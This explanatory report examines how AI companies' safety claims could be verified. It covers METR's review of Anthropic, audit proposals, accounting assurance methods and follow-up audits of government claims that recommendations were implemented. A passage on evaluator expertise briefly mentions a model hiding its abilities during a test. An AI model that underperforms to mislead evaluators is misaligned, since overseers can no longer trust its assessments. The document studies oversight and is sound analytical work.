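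The August risk report included another disclosure of this kind. Anthropic runs automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on some traffic from contractors, amounting to 133 million chats, according to The Next Web. For those eleven months, the statement "our filters are in operation" would have been true only of the ordinary service. METR's two published reviews of the August report dealt with other sections, so the public has only Anthropic's account of this lapse. Still, a company that wanted to overstate its safeguards would be unlikely to volunteer this information.

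### The dispute over a factor of two

METR's most extensive work at Anthropic concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

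Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the company's main index of benchmark scores, METR estimated a 1.9-fold increase in speed, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up but was very unsure of this.

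In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

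The measurements were too uncertain to show whether Anthropic was above or below 2, though the company could reply that 1.97 is less than 2 and that it thought the true figure was probably lower still. By publishing "not yet" and keeping its doubts private, Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it had itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

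Anthropic was describing a danger, not a safety measure, so this is not strictly overstated completion. It has a similar effect on readers, though, because a company that understates how far a danger has advanced will seem to have more time to finish its safeguards.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible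 scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

### Proposals for regular audits

METR's reviews mostly assess how dangerous the models are. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose a narrower check, in which an independent party assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. They compare options for who does the reviews, what information reviewers use, how they judge compliance, how much they publish and how the findings affect the company's decisions. They group these options into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so that a company could start with a modest review.

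The dispute about Google's Deep Think shows what such a review could add. The Midas Project had to guess from a launch date which model Deep Think was running on. A reviewer with access to Google's deployment records could have checked which model it was and when the company ran its safety tests. But the reviewer would still have had to decide whether the update was a "material increase in performance", since Google had set no figure for that. Companies that promise the least can pass a compliance review most easily, so readers would also need an assessment of the framework itself.

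Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn of security risks, cost and damage to the company's reputation. Reputational damage is a fair objection if reviewers publish a mistaken finding before the company can respond, but a strange one if the review finds a real breach.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote a broader kind of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes that outside auditors with deep and secure access to private information should check companies' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much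 as outside testers already do. The next two involve progressively more access and less trust in what the company provides. At the fourth, auditors verify the company's conduct continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

The levels resemble the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance, and could make audit results much easier to interpret. For example, one auditor of the insider-threat programme might read the policy and interview the security chief, while another might pull a year of logs directly from the servers and check them for tampering. If both found no problems and wrote only that the programme was "verified", a reader would have trouble telling that the second finding deserves far more confidence. The highest level is still an aspiration, because auditors don't yet have all the technical tools needed to detect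 determined deception.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way of measuring that risk. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, independent scientists could take part, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good.

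Cotra is probably right about claims such as "the risk is low", but many status claims are much simpler. An auditor doesn't need a science of misalignment to check whether filters ran on contractor traffic in December, or whether a company finished its tests before a launch. Regular audits could start with these claims while researchers work on the harder ones. But the public might take a clean audit of the simple claims as proof that the model is safe.

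### Whether the reviewers can be trusted

METR began the October review under older terms that gave it less access than it has now. Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now work at Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

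Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first promised this access in September. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and that the two organisations are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many of these reviewers would have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

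METR's record is some evidence of its independence from Anthropic. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion, that another was far from adequate, and that the company may have crossed a warning threshold without saying so. Reviewers doing friends a favour probably wouldn't have published any of that. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's risk rating each time, and so much of the evidence is secret that outsiders can't test whether a reviewer without such ties would have done the same.

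The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which gives METR some protection, though less than a law would.

Paying reviewers also creates a conflict of interest. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic's stated criteria also bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. These are good rules, but unpaid reviewers must find other funding, and two and a half full-time staff can cover only a small part of a company of Anthropic's size. If companies paid into a common fund, as the Brennan Center suggested for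 election pledges, reviewers could hire more people without relying on the company they were reviewing.

Giving reviewers inside access also creates another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and, in May, probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on company equipment, as Anthropic does with its METR team. This protects the data better than sending copies out, but it gives the company more control over what reviewers can see and take away.

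Reviewers gain little from access if they don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes. People who work on evaluations told Staufer and colleagues that the field still judges evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. This makes it hard for newcomers to prove themselves and favours a small group with close knowledge of the companies. A firm experienced in checking records might be better than METR at finding out whether a control ran all year, but much worse at judging whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test.

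## How accounting assurance checks a claim of completion

Every year, auditors check whether companies have done what their accounts report. They call this work assurance. An independent practitioner examines evidence and states a conclusion about whether a report meets set criteria. Accountants developed these methods for financial reports but now also apply them to computer security and greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the steps would also work for an AI company's safety measures.

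### Breaking a claim into assertions

Auditors test a company's accounts claim by claim, because one claim can be wrong while the others are right. They call these claims assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, sorts assertions into five categories: that assets exist and recorded transactions occurred, that nothing is missing, that the amounts are right, that the company owns its assets and owes its debts, and that it has described everything properly. Auditors may use a different set if it covers the errors that could matter. International standards, for instance, list accuracy and cut-off (recording events in the right period) separately.

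Four of these assertions are especially useful for checking status claims. Suppose an AI company writes, "In 2025 we reviewed the access rights of all 400 people who can reach our model weights."

| Assertion | What it means here | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The 400 reviews took place | Pick names from the company's list and ask for each review file |
| Completeness | Nobody with access is missing from the list | Pick accounts from the access system and look for them on the list |
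| Accuracy | Each file gives the person's true access rights | Compare the file with the system's settings on that date |
| Cut-off | The reviews took place in 2025 | Check the timestamps of files from late December and early January |

A cut-off error is the simplest form of overstated completion. If a company reports its last 50 reviews as finished in 2025 but staff carried them out in January 2026, it has overstated what it finished by the end of 2025, even though it did all the work.

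### Testing in both directions

To catch overstatement, an auditor has to start from the claim and look for the records that support it. Suppose a company claims to have done 400 reviews but did only 360. An auditor who picks names from the list of 400 and asks for the files has a one in ten chance of hitting a missing review each time, and after 20 picks the chance of having found at least one is about 88%. But an auditor who starts from the 360 files that exist will find every one of them on the company's list and detect no error.

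Checking for omissions requires working in the opposite direction. If a company had four security incidents but reported three, an auditor who starts from the report will confirm those three and miss the fourth. To find it, someone has to start from the logs and check that each incident appears in the report. Anthropic's staff found the company's fourth cybersecurity incident in roughly this way, while gathering test transcripts for METR.

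A company can make itself look safer by listing measures it hasn't finished or by leaving out failures. The auditor therefore needs to start from the company's claims and look for records that support each measure, then start from the records and check that the company reported each incident. A claim such as "our filters ran all year" needs the second kind of test, because the error would be a gap in filtering that the company never recorded as a gap and that only the traffic logs would show.

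### Which evidence counts for more

Under PCAOB rules, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original rather than a copy. The company's own data are more reliable if it has good controls over how staff produce them. An auditor can't make up for weak evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so hearing ten managers describe the same policy adds little to hearing one.

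If a company claims that it cuts off people's access when they leave, an auditor would get the best evidence by trying to log in with a former employee's account. A log that the auditor extracts from the system would be the next best evidence, followed by a spreadsheet that the security team has prepared, and finally a manager's assurance that the process works. Under PCAOB rules, asking staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control is effective. Watching staff work is better, but it covers only that moment, and people may behave differently when they know an auditor is present.

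A company can also alter an electronic record from an outside source before passing it to the auditor, just as an AI company could alter its cloud provider's access logs before forwarding them to a reviewer. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a rule requires auditors to find out where such records came from and how the company handled them (PCAOB, 2025). They must also test whether the company changed the records, or test the controls that should prevent changes. Even so, the profession doesn't expect auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries, and an ordinary audit could miss a skilful one.

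Management's word plays a defined but limited part in assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt. Its general standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), requires auditors to ask the company for a written representation that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, and that confirms its measurement against the criteria. The auditor must compare this with the other evidence and consider whether the people signing are likely to know the facts. If they refuse to sign, the auditor must reconsider their integrity and how far to trust the other information they have supplied.

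In an audit, management's written representation supplements other evidence and can't replace it. Most self-reports on AI safety contain little besides such statements, and usually no named person has signed them. The Brennan Center asked Amazon for a statement on its progress, which is the kind of evidence that proves least in an audit. A signature still has some value because it makes a named person answerable for the claim.

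### Limited and reasonable assurance

The word "assured" can describe two quite different amounts of work. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive conclusion, for example that the programme operated as described in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong.

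An auditor giving limited assurance might mainly conduct interviews and check whether the quarterly totals look plausible, with little or no testing of controls. The IAASB requires the report to describe the work and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement, so that readers don't mistake it for a fuller check. Readers need the description because limited assurance can range from barely useful to just short of reasonable assurance, and auditors can't ordinarily quantify it.

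Reasonable assurance isn't certainty either. Auditors test only some items, rely on judgement, and often have evidence that is persuasive without being conclusive.

Auditors aren't limited to a pass or a fail. An auditor who finds one serious but contained problem gives a qualified conclusion, which accepts the report "except for" that problem. If the problem affects the report as a whole, the conclusion is adverse. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. The IAASB also permits separate conclusions on separate parts of a report, at different levels of assurance, so an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a company revokes access on time and only limited assurance about its alerts.

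### Why auditors insist on criteria

Before accepting the work, an auditor must establish that there are suitable criteria for measuring the company's claim. The IAASB requires these criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to readers of the report. Criteria are reliable if different people would get reasonably consistent results when applying them. Without suitable criteria, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding".

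The standard illustrates this with customer satisfaction. One company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. Both are defensible but produce different results, and a reader who doesn't know which one the company used can't tell what "satisfied" means.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power would have failed the test of suitable criteria. The promise had at least three readings. Before checking any figures, an auditor would have had to get the company to choose one, specify the total that the 20% was measured against, and define which projects counted. Limited assurance wouldn't have helped, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. If a company won't supply usable criteria, the auditor should normally turn down the engagement. The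 company's board would then at least know that nobody could verify the claim as written.

### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors distinguish three steps between a promise and its result. A control is suitably designed if it would do its job when people followed it. It is implemented if it exists and people use it. It has operating effectiveness if it worked as described throughout a given period. If a company has a good rule for revoking access and software to apply it, but often revokes access late, the control is suitably designed and implemented but lacks operating effectiveness.

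Companies that store or process data for others often commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines their controls over security and related matters. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* says that a Type 1 report covers the company's description of its system and the design of its controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked effectively over a period. A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, as the Journal of Accountancy explains, so a customer can see which controls failed, and how, even when the overall opinion is favourable.

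Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* advises readers who receive a Type 1 report to ask why the company chose it and whether a Type 2 will follow. The reasons can be innocent. One company may have finished its controls last month and have no year of operation to examine, while a merger may have changed another's systems so much that it has to start again.

The label "Type 2" doesn't show how long a period a report covers. Wolf & Company says that twelve months is common and that the usual range is six to eighteen. The report on the British technology company ANS (2025) covers August 2024 to July 2025. QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025) covers only the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. Three months may be enough to test a control that runs daily, but a yearly review of access rights might not have happened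 in that time. Each report also covers a named system, so it wouldn't support a claim about the company's other computers. An AI company with a clean report on its customer service system could still have weak protection on the machines where it trains models.

### What an auditor would request

The claim "we have an insider-threat programme" has no date, no scope and no stage, so an auditor would begin by agreeing with the company on a version that somebody can test. It might read: "From January to December 2025, we monitored all access to unreleased model weights, investigated every high-priority alert within one working day, and removed access within 24 hours of a person's departure." The auditor would then request roughly the following:

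1. Every version of the policy in force during the year, with approval dates and the name of the person in charge.
2. An inventory of the systems that hold unreleased weights, along with cloud bills and hardware records that would reveal any system missing from it.
3. A list of everyone with access to those systems, which an administrator exports while the auditor watches.
4. The names and leaving dates of all departing staff and contractors, taken from payroll and the contractors' agencies and not from the security team.
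5. The system logs that show when each of those people lost access.
6. All high-priority alerts for the year, with the time each arrived, who investigated it and why they closed it.
7. The history of changes to the alert rules, to find any periods when somebody had switched a rule off.
8. Permission to run a trial in which an account of the auditor's choosing attempts a forbidden but harmless download.
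9. Records of incidents, approved exceptions, internal audit findings and staff complaints about the programme.
10. A representation, signed by the head of security, that these records are complete.

The second and fourth requests are the easiest to overlook and among the most important. If the security team supplies its own list of people who left, it has probably dealt properly with everyone on the list, because it knew about them. Failures are more likely to involve someone missing from the list, such as a contractor whose departure nobody reported. PCAOB rules therefore require auditors who use a company's data to test whether the data are accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that they are.

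The auditor also has to look for evidence against the company's claim, which is the purpose of the ninth request. Under IAASB rules, practitioners must consider all relevant evidence, whether it supports the claim or contradicts it. For example, a year of spotless alert records would be much less convincing if investigators had made three complaints that they had no time to read the alerts.

### What 59 clean cases prove

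An auditor who can't check every alert can check a random sample. Suppose investigators really mishandle 5% of alerts, so that each alert has a 95% chance of being handled correctly. The chance that a random sample of 59 contains no failures is then:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the failure rate is 5% or more, an auditor who checks 59 cases will find no failures less than one time in twenty. Auditors therefore say that 59 cases with no failures give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 cases, the chance of finding no failures at a 5% failure rate is 5.1%, just over the one-in-twenty limit. Forty cases with no failures would give only 87% confidence.

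If one of the 59 cases fails, confidence that the failure rate is below 5% drops to about 80%, and the auditor would need 93 cases with no more than one failure to reach 95%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need 299 cases with no failures.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The auditor chose the cases at random. If the company chose them, or the auditor took the 59 most convenient ones, the arithmetic doesn't apply.
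- The list from which the auditor drew the sample was complete. An alert that nobody logged has no chance of selection.
- The auditor recognises every failure. If half of the failures look like successes on paper, the chance of a clean sample at a 5% failure rate rises from 5% to 22%.
- The list is long compared with the sample. For a list of only 100 alerts with five failures, the chance of missing all five falls to about 1%, so the formula is too cautious for short lists.

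The 95% also describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this company's failure rate is below 5%. That chance depends partly on how likely a high rate seemed before the test, so a clean sample deserves less confidence if the company has a record of lapses.

A good programme can also fail the test. One that mishandles 2% of alerts is well within the 5% limit, yet a sample of 59 would include at least one mishandled alert about 70% of the time. Auditors who want to avoid failing good programmes need larger samples.

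For protecting model weights, a 5% limit may be too high. If 400 people left during the year, a 5% failure rate would mean that 20 of them kept their access too long, and a thief needs only one account. An auditor doesn't have to sample here, because PCAOB rules allow testing every item, for example when the procedure can be automated. A short script could compare all 400 leaving dates with the access logs. Sampling is more useful for alerts, where a person has to read the file and judge whether the investigator did the work properly.

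Auditors can also pick cases that look risky, such as departures of staff with administrator rights. This is a good way to find problems, but the results can't be used to estimate the failure rate among the other cases. A sensible auditor of an insider-threat programme would check all the riskiest cases and a random sample of the others, and report the two sets of results separately.

### How Toshiba overstated its progress

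Percentage-of-completion accounting lets companies report revenue from partly finished work, but they can misuse it. A builder that spends five years on a power station, for example, can divide its costs to date by the total cost it expects and report that share of the contract price as revenue before the station is finished. If it comes to expect a loss on the contract, it must report the entire loss immediately, including the part that will arise in later years.

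The weak point is the estimate of total cost. The table shows a hypothetical contract worth ¥100 billion, on which the company has spent ¥40 billion.

| | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | ¥80 billion | ¥120 billion |
| Share complete | 50% | 33% |
| Revenue to date | ¥50 billion | ¥33 billion |
| Result to report | Profit of ¥10 billion | Loss of ¥20 billion |

A company that learns of the higher cost but keeps using the old estimate reports a profit of ¥10 billion instead of a loss of ¥20 billion. The ¥40 billion it has spent is real, so it can overstate its progress without forging an invoice, simply by reporting too little remaining work.

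In December 2015 the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission's *Recommendation for Administrative Monetary Penalty Payment Order for Violation of Disclosure Requirements* (2015) found that Toshiba, the Japanese electronics and engineering group, had for years overstated sales and understated provisions for losses on some of its percentage-of-completion projects. It had also understated costs in its television, computer and semiconductor businesses. Together, these errors raised reported net income from ¥3.2 billion to ¥70.1 billion for the year to March 2012, and from ¥13.4 billion to ¥77.4 billion for the following year. The regulator recommended a penalty of about ¥7.4 billion.

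Investigators appointed by Toshiba put its overstatement of operating profits since 2008 at ¥151.8 billion, according to *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal* (Smith, 2015). *Amended Complaint* (2015), a court filing by investors who sued Toshiba, quotes the investigators' report. One of the report's examples is a $7.6 billion power plant contract held by Westinghouse, Toshiba's American nuclear subsidiary. Westinghouse expected $401 million in additional costs on the contract in the third quarter of the 2013 financial year, but Toshiba used a figure of $293 million.

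Toshiba's auditor saw the difference and, according to the *Amended Complaint*, "insisted" on the higher figure because Toshiba had no specific grounds for the lower one. Toshiba refused, and the auditor eventually agreed to treat the difference as an error too small to matter. Toshiba's reported loss on the project was $107 million too low that quarter. The complaint presents the investors' side, but on this point it relies on a report that Toshiba commissioned.

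Pressure from above explains much of the misreporting. Strategic Finance's *Toshiba's Toxic Culture* notes that managers have considerable discretion over how much progress to report, and describes truthful estimates at Toshiba as "too embarrassing" to pass up to superiors. The investigators found that top management was involved. Hisao Tanaka, the president who resigned, denied telling employees to inflate profits, according to Nippon.com's *Corporate Governance*.

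The case also shows why the direction of testing matters. An auditor who started from Toshiba's recorded costs would have found a real cost behind each entry. To find the missing costs, the auditor had to start from Westinghouse's estimates and ask why the accounts left them out. An AI company could make the same mistake by announcing that it had finished eight of its ten planned safeguards when its engineers had already concluded that it needed fifteen. All eight would exist, but the company would have finished 53% of the safeguards it needed, not 80%.

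Investigators reviewed a limited number of Toshiba's percentage-of-completion projects, which they chose partly for their size or losses, so they couldn't tell how common the practice was across the company.

### A new standard for claims that aren't about money

Assurance on companies' environmental and social claims is the closest existing parallel to assurance on AI safety, since it also covers policies, targets and progress that bank statements cannot confirm. The IAASB issued a standard for assurance on such claims, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. According to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), the standard applies to reports on periods starting on or after 15 December 2026, and to reports on the position at a single date on or after that day.

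ISSA 5000 will not apply to most reports that companies publish in December 2026. For a company whose financial year matches the calendar year, the first full year the standard covers is 2027, and the auditor would normally report on that year in 2028. Someone who read only that the standard "took effect in December 2026" could think that all auditors were already using it. Only some are, because its terms allow early use.

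The IAASB can't require anyone to follow its standards, so each country decides whether to adopt them. In September 2026, the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard (ISSA 5000) or a local equivalent, in some cases only for voluntary work. They included the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. Australia's version applies to periods from January 2025, and Japan's begins in April 2027. In the United States, the accountants' professional body is working to align its standards with ISSA 5000, and the European Commission is preparing rules for mandatory limited assurance based on it.

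The IAASB designed ISSA 5000 for both accountants and other practitioners, and for use with any suitable reporting framework. That is encouraging for AI safety, where the people who understand the subject are rarely accountants. However, a practitioner checking a separate report on AI safety would more naturally use the general standard, ISAE 3000, which has been available for over a decade. Companies lack a framework for writing the reports, with agreed definitions of terms such as "implemented" and "red-teamed".

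### Whether the comparison holds

The lack of agreed criteria is the most serious objection to applying these methods to AI safety. Accountants can tell whether a company has recorded a loss in the right year because rule-makers have spent decades deciding what a loss is. Nobody has done the same for "acceptable risk" or "adequate safeguards". An auditor who gave an opinion on such claims would make them seem more precise than they are.

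Under IAASB rules, if suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, a practitioner can give assurance on that aspect, and may need to make clear that the conclusion doesn't cover the rest. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company revoked access within 24 hours and give no opinion on whether its model weights were safe. Companies might commission assurance on whatever they do best, but an independent body could reduce this risk by choosing which claims auditors have to check.

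Outside evidence is also scarcer for an insider-threat programme than for financial accounts. An auditor of accounts can ask a bank to confirm a balance or a customer to confirm a debt, but no outsider has a record of whether an investigator read a particular alert. Payroll firms and cloud providers can confirm some facts about the programme, but auditors would have to rely more than usual on the company's own logs and on tests they run themselves.

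Critics also point out that the company being audited pays the auditor, who may fear losing the client. Toshiba's history has evidence for and against this worry. Ernst & Young ShinNihon gave way over the Westinghouse costs, but Toshiba's next auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers Aarata, did not. In April 2017 it declined to approve Toshiba's results after a whistleblower at Westinghouse raised concerns, and Toshiba published them without its approval, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. That August the firm gave Toshiba's annual accounts a qualified opinion over cut-off, because it believed that some or all of the Westinghouse losses belonged in the previous year, according to Nuclear Monitor, an anti-nuclear campaign newsletter.

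Two episodes can't show how often payment influences auditors, and PricewaterhouseCoopers Aarata probably found it easier to refuse because a regulator had just punished its predecessor, Ernst & Young ShinNihon. The Financial Services Agency's *Disciplinary action against an Audit firm and Certified Public Accountants* (2015) records that ShinNihon's partners had negligently approved misstated accounts for three financial years. The agency barred the firm from taking new clients for three months and suspended individual accountants for up to six months. It also began proceedings for a penalty of ¥2.1 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *Commencement Of A Hearing Procedure Regarding Administrative Monetary Penalty Payment Order* (2015).

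Those three years of clean opinions support another objection, that audits can reassure the public just when it should worry. The regulator found negligence, and the auditor had the correct figure for the Westinghouse contract. That makes it a weak excuse here that no auditor can catch everything a determined client hides.

A better defence of auditing is that people see the scandals but cannot count the managers who corrected a figure because they knew an auditor would ask about it. But this argument could be used to excuse any number of failures. The Toshiba case is most useful for showing what auditors need besides good methods. Ernst & Young ShinNihon had the standards, the access and the correct number, and lacked only the resolve to refuse its client. A regulator could punish it for that. An accounting firm that approved a false safety report might face discipline from its profession,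 but a specialist AI evaluator that did the same would, in most places, risk only its reputation.

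## How often follow-up audits overturn a claim of "implemented"

Anyone reading an unchecked claim of completion wants to know how often such claims turn out to be false. The best figures come from governments. Public auditors recommend changes to departments, the departments later report that they have made them, and some auditors go back to check. An auditor overturns a department's claim when it gives the recommendation a lower status than the department did.

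### Who decides that a recommendation is finished

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decides itself whether a recommendation has been implemented. According to GAO's *Recommendations*, each recommendation stays open until it is labeled "Closed-implemented" or "Closed-not implemented". The second label allows GAO to close an abandoned recommendation without recording it as implemented.

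In 2008, GAO said that its staff update the status of each recommendation at least once a year. They may interview agency officials, obtain documents, search the agency's databases or ask the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. A senior executive and GAO's quality office review any report that a recommendation has been implemented. GAO's description sets no minimum for the evidence, so an interview might sometimes be enough if both reviewers accept it. GAO may have changed the procedure since 2008.

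GAO marks about 75% of its recommendations "implemented" within four years. That figure doesn't measure how often agencies overstate their progress, because it counts GAO's verdicts and not the agencies' claims. GAO notes that a 2019 law generally requires agencies to publish their own reports on unimplemented recommendations. Outsiders can now compare those reports with GAO's list.

An agency and its inspector general don't always list the same open recommendations. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how the Department of Health and Human Services counted 454 open recommendations from its inspector general, who counted 486. The department said the other 32 were addressed to states or grantees. POGO found this explanation insufficient because the law requires a status for each recommendation. If the explanation is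 right, the department left the 32 off its list but did not report unfinished work as finished.

Australian departments decide for themselves when to close a recommendation. In the Australian National Audit Office's (ANAO) annual survey, they reported that within two years they had implemented 80% of the 161 recommendations it made in 2021–22. Since 2019 the ANAO has also published eight audits of whether agencies did what they had agreed to do. Unlike GAO's figures, these audits give both the agency's verdict and the auditors' verdict on the same recommendation.

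### What the Australian auditors found

ANAO marks a recommendation "implemented" if evidence shows that the agency took the agreed action and met the recommendation's intent. "Largely implemented" means that the action fell short of that intent or wasn't completed, and "partly implemented" means that it fell well short or had only been started. "Not implemented" covers both action that didn't address the intent and cases with no supporting evidence, so an agency that did the work but lost the records could get the lowest rating.

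ANAO audited the Department of Defence in 2021. In November 2024, it reported on the National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA), which leads federal policy on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and on Indigenous Business Australia, which supports Indigenous businesses. The most recent audit, *Implementation of Auditor-General Recommendations* (2026), covers the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The table counts only ANAO's own recommendations that an audited agency had reported as implemented.

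| Agency | Reported as implemented | Fully | Largely | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, 2021 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All audits before November 2024, including Defence | 72 | 42 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| NIAA, 2024 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Indigenous Business Australia, 2024 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry, Science and Resources, 2026 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, counting Defence once | 103 | 61 | 16 | 21 | 5 |

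If anything short of full implementation counts as an overturn, the auditors overturned 42 of the 103 claims, or 41%. If "largely" implemented counts as implemented, they overturned 26, or 25%. Only five claims fell into the lowest category, so agencies seldom claimed credit for doing nothing. Usually they had done some of the work but stopped too early.

Defence also told the auditors that it had implemented 12 of 18 recommendations from parliamentary committees, but they found it had implemented only eight, so at least four of the 12 claims were wrong. Audits confirmed claims of unfinished work more often. The NIAA described eight of ten parliamentary recommendations as ongoing or partly done and two as finished, and ANAO agreed on all ten.

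These results make the 80% that agencies reported in the annual survey look less impressive. If a quarter of those claims of implementation were also wrong by the more lenient measure, the figure would fall to about 60%.

State and provincial auditors also publish follow-up figures, but an overturn rate can't be calculated from a single verdict on each recommendation. British Columbia's auditor found that public bodies had implemented 66% of 151 recommendations from 29 audits, according to ILR Today's *Government implemented two-thirds of recommendations to improve programs and services* (2025). The South Australian Auditor-General counted 28 of 64 recommendations as completed and 31 as in progress. Neither count shows how many recommendations the agencies had said were finished.

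Queensland public bodies, which assess their own progress, report full implementation much less often than respondents to the federal survey. According to the Queensland Parliament, they had fully implemented 43% of the recommendations made between 2016–17 and 2023–24 and partially implemented 52%. The first figure is lower partly because some of the recommendations were recent. But officials may also find it easier to be accurate when they can choose "partially", whereas ANAO's published survey results divide answers only into implemented and not implemented.

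### How the claims failed

Some agencies closed recommendations based on a plan. ANAO had asked the NIAA to check that Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory had a real say in decisions about remote housing. The NIAA closed this recommendation in November 2022, citing a plan to place an officer in the territory's housing department. The officer did not start until June 2023, and the workplan did not make clear how the job would provide the checks. In a June 2025 audit, ANAO found that the NIAA had closed another recommendation before making planned changes to a reporting system.

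The industry department made a similar mistake when it closed a recommendation to apply the government's guide for regulators before staff had finished the work. In its reply to ANAO, the department said that the actions had been "either completed or well advanced", which may be accurate but does not justify closing the recommendation.

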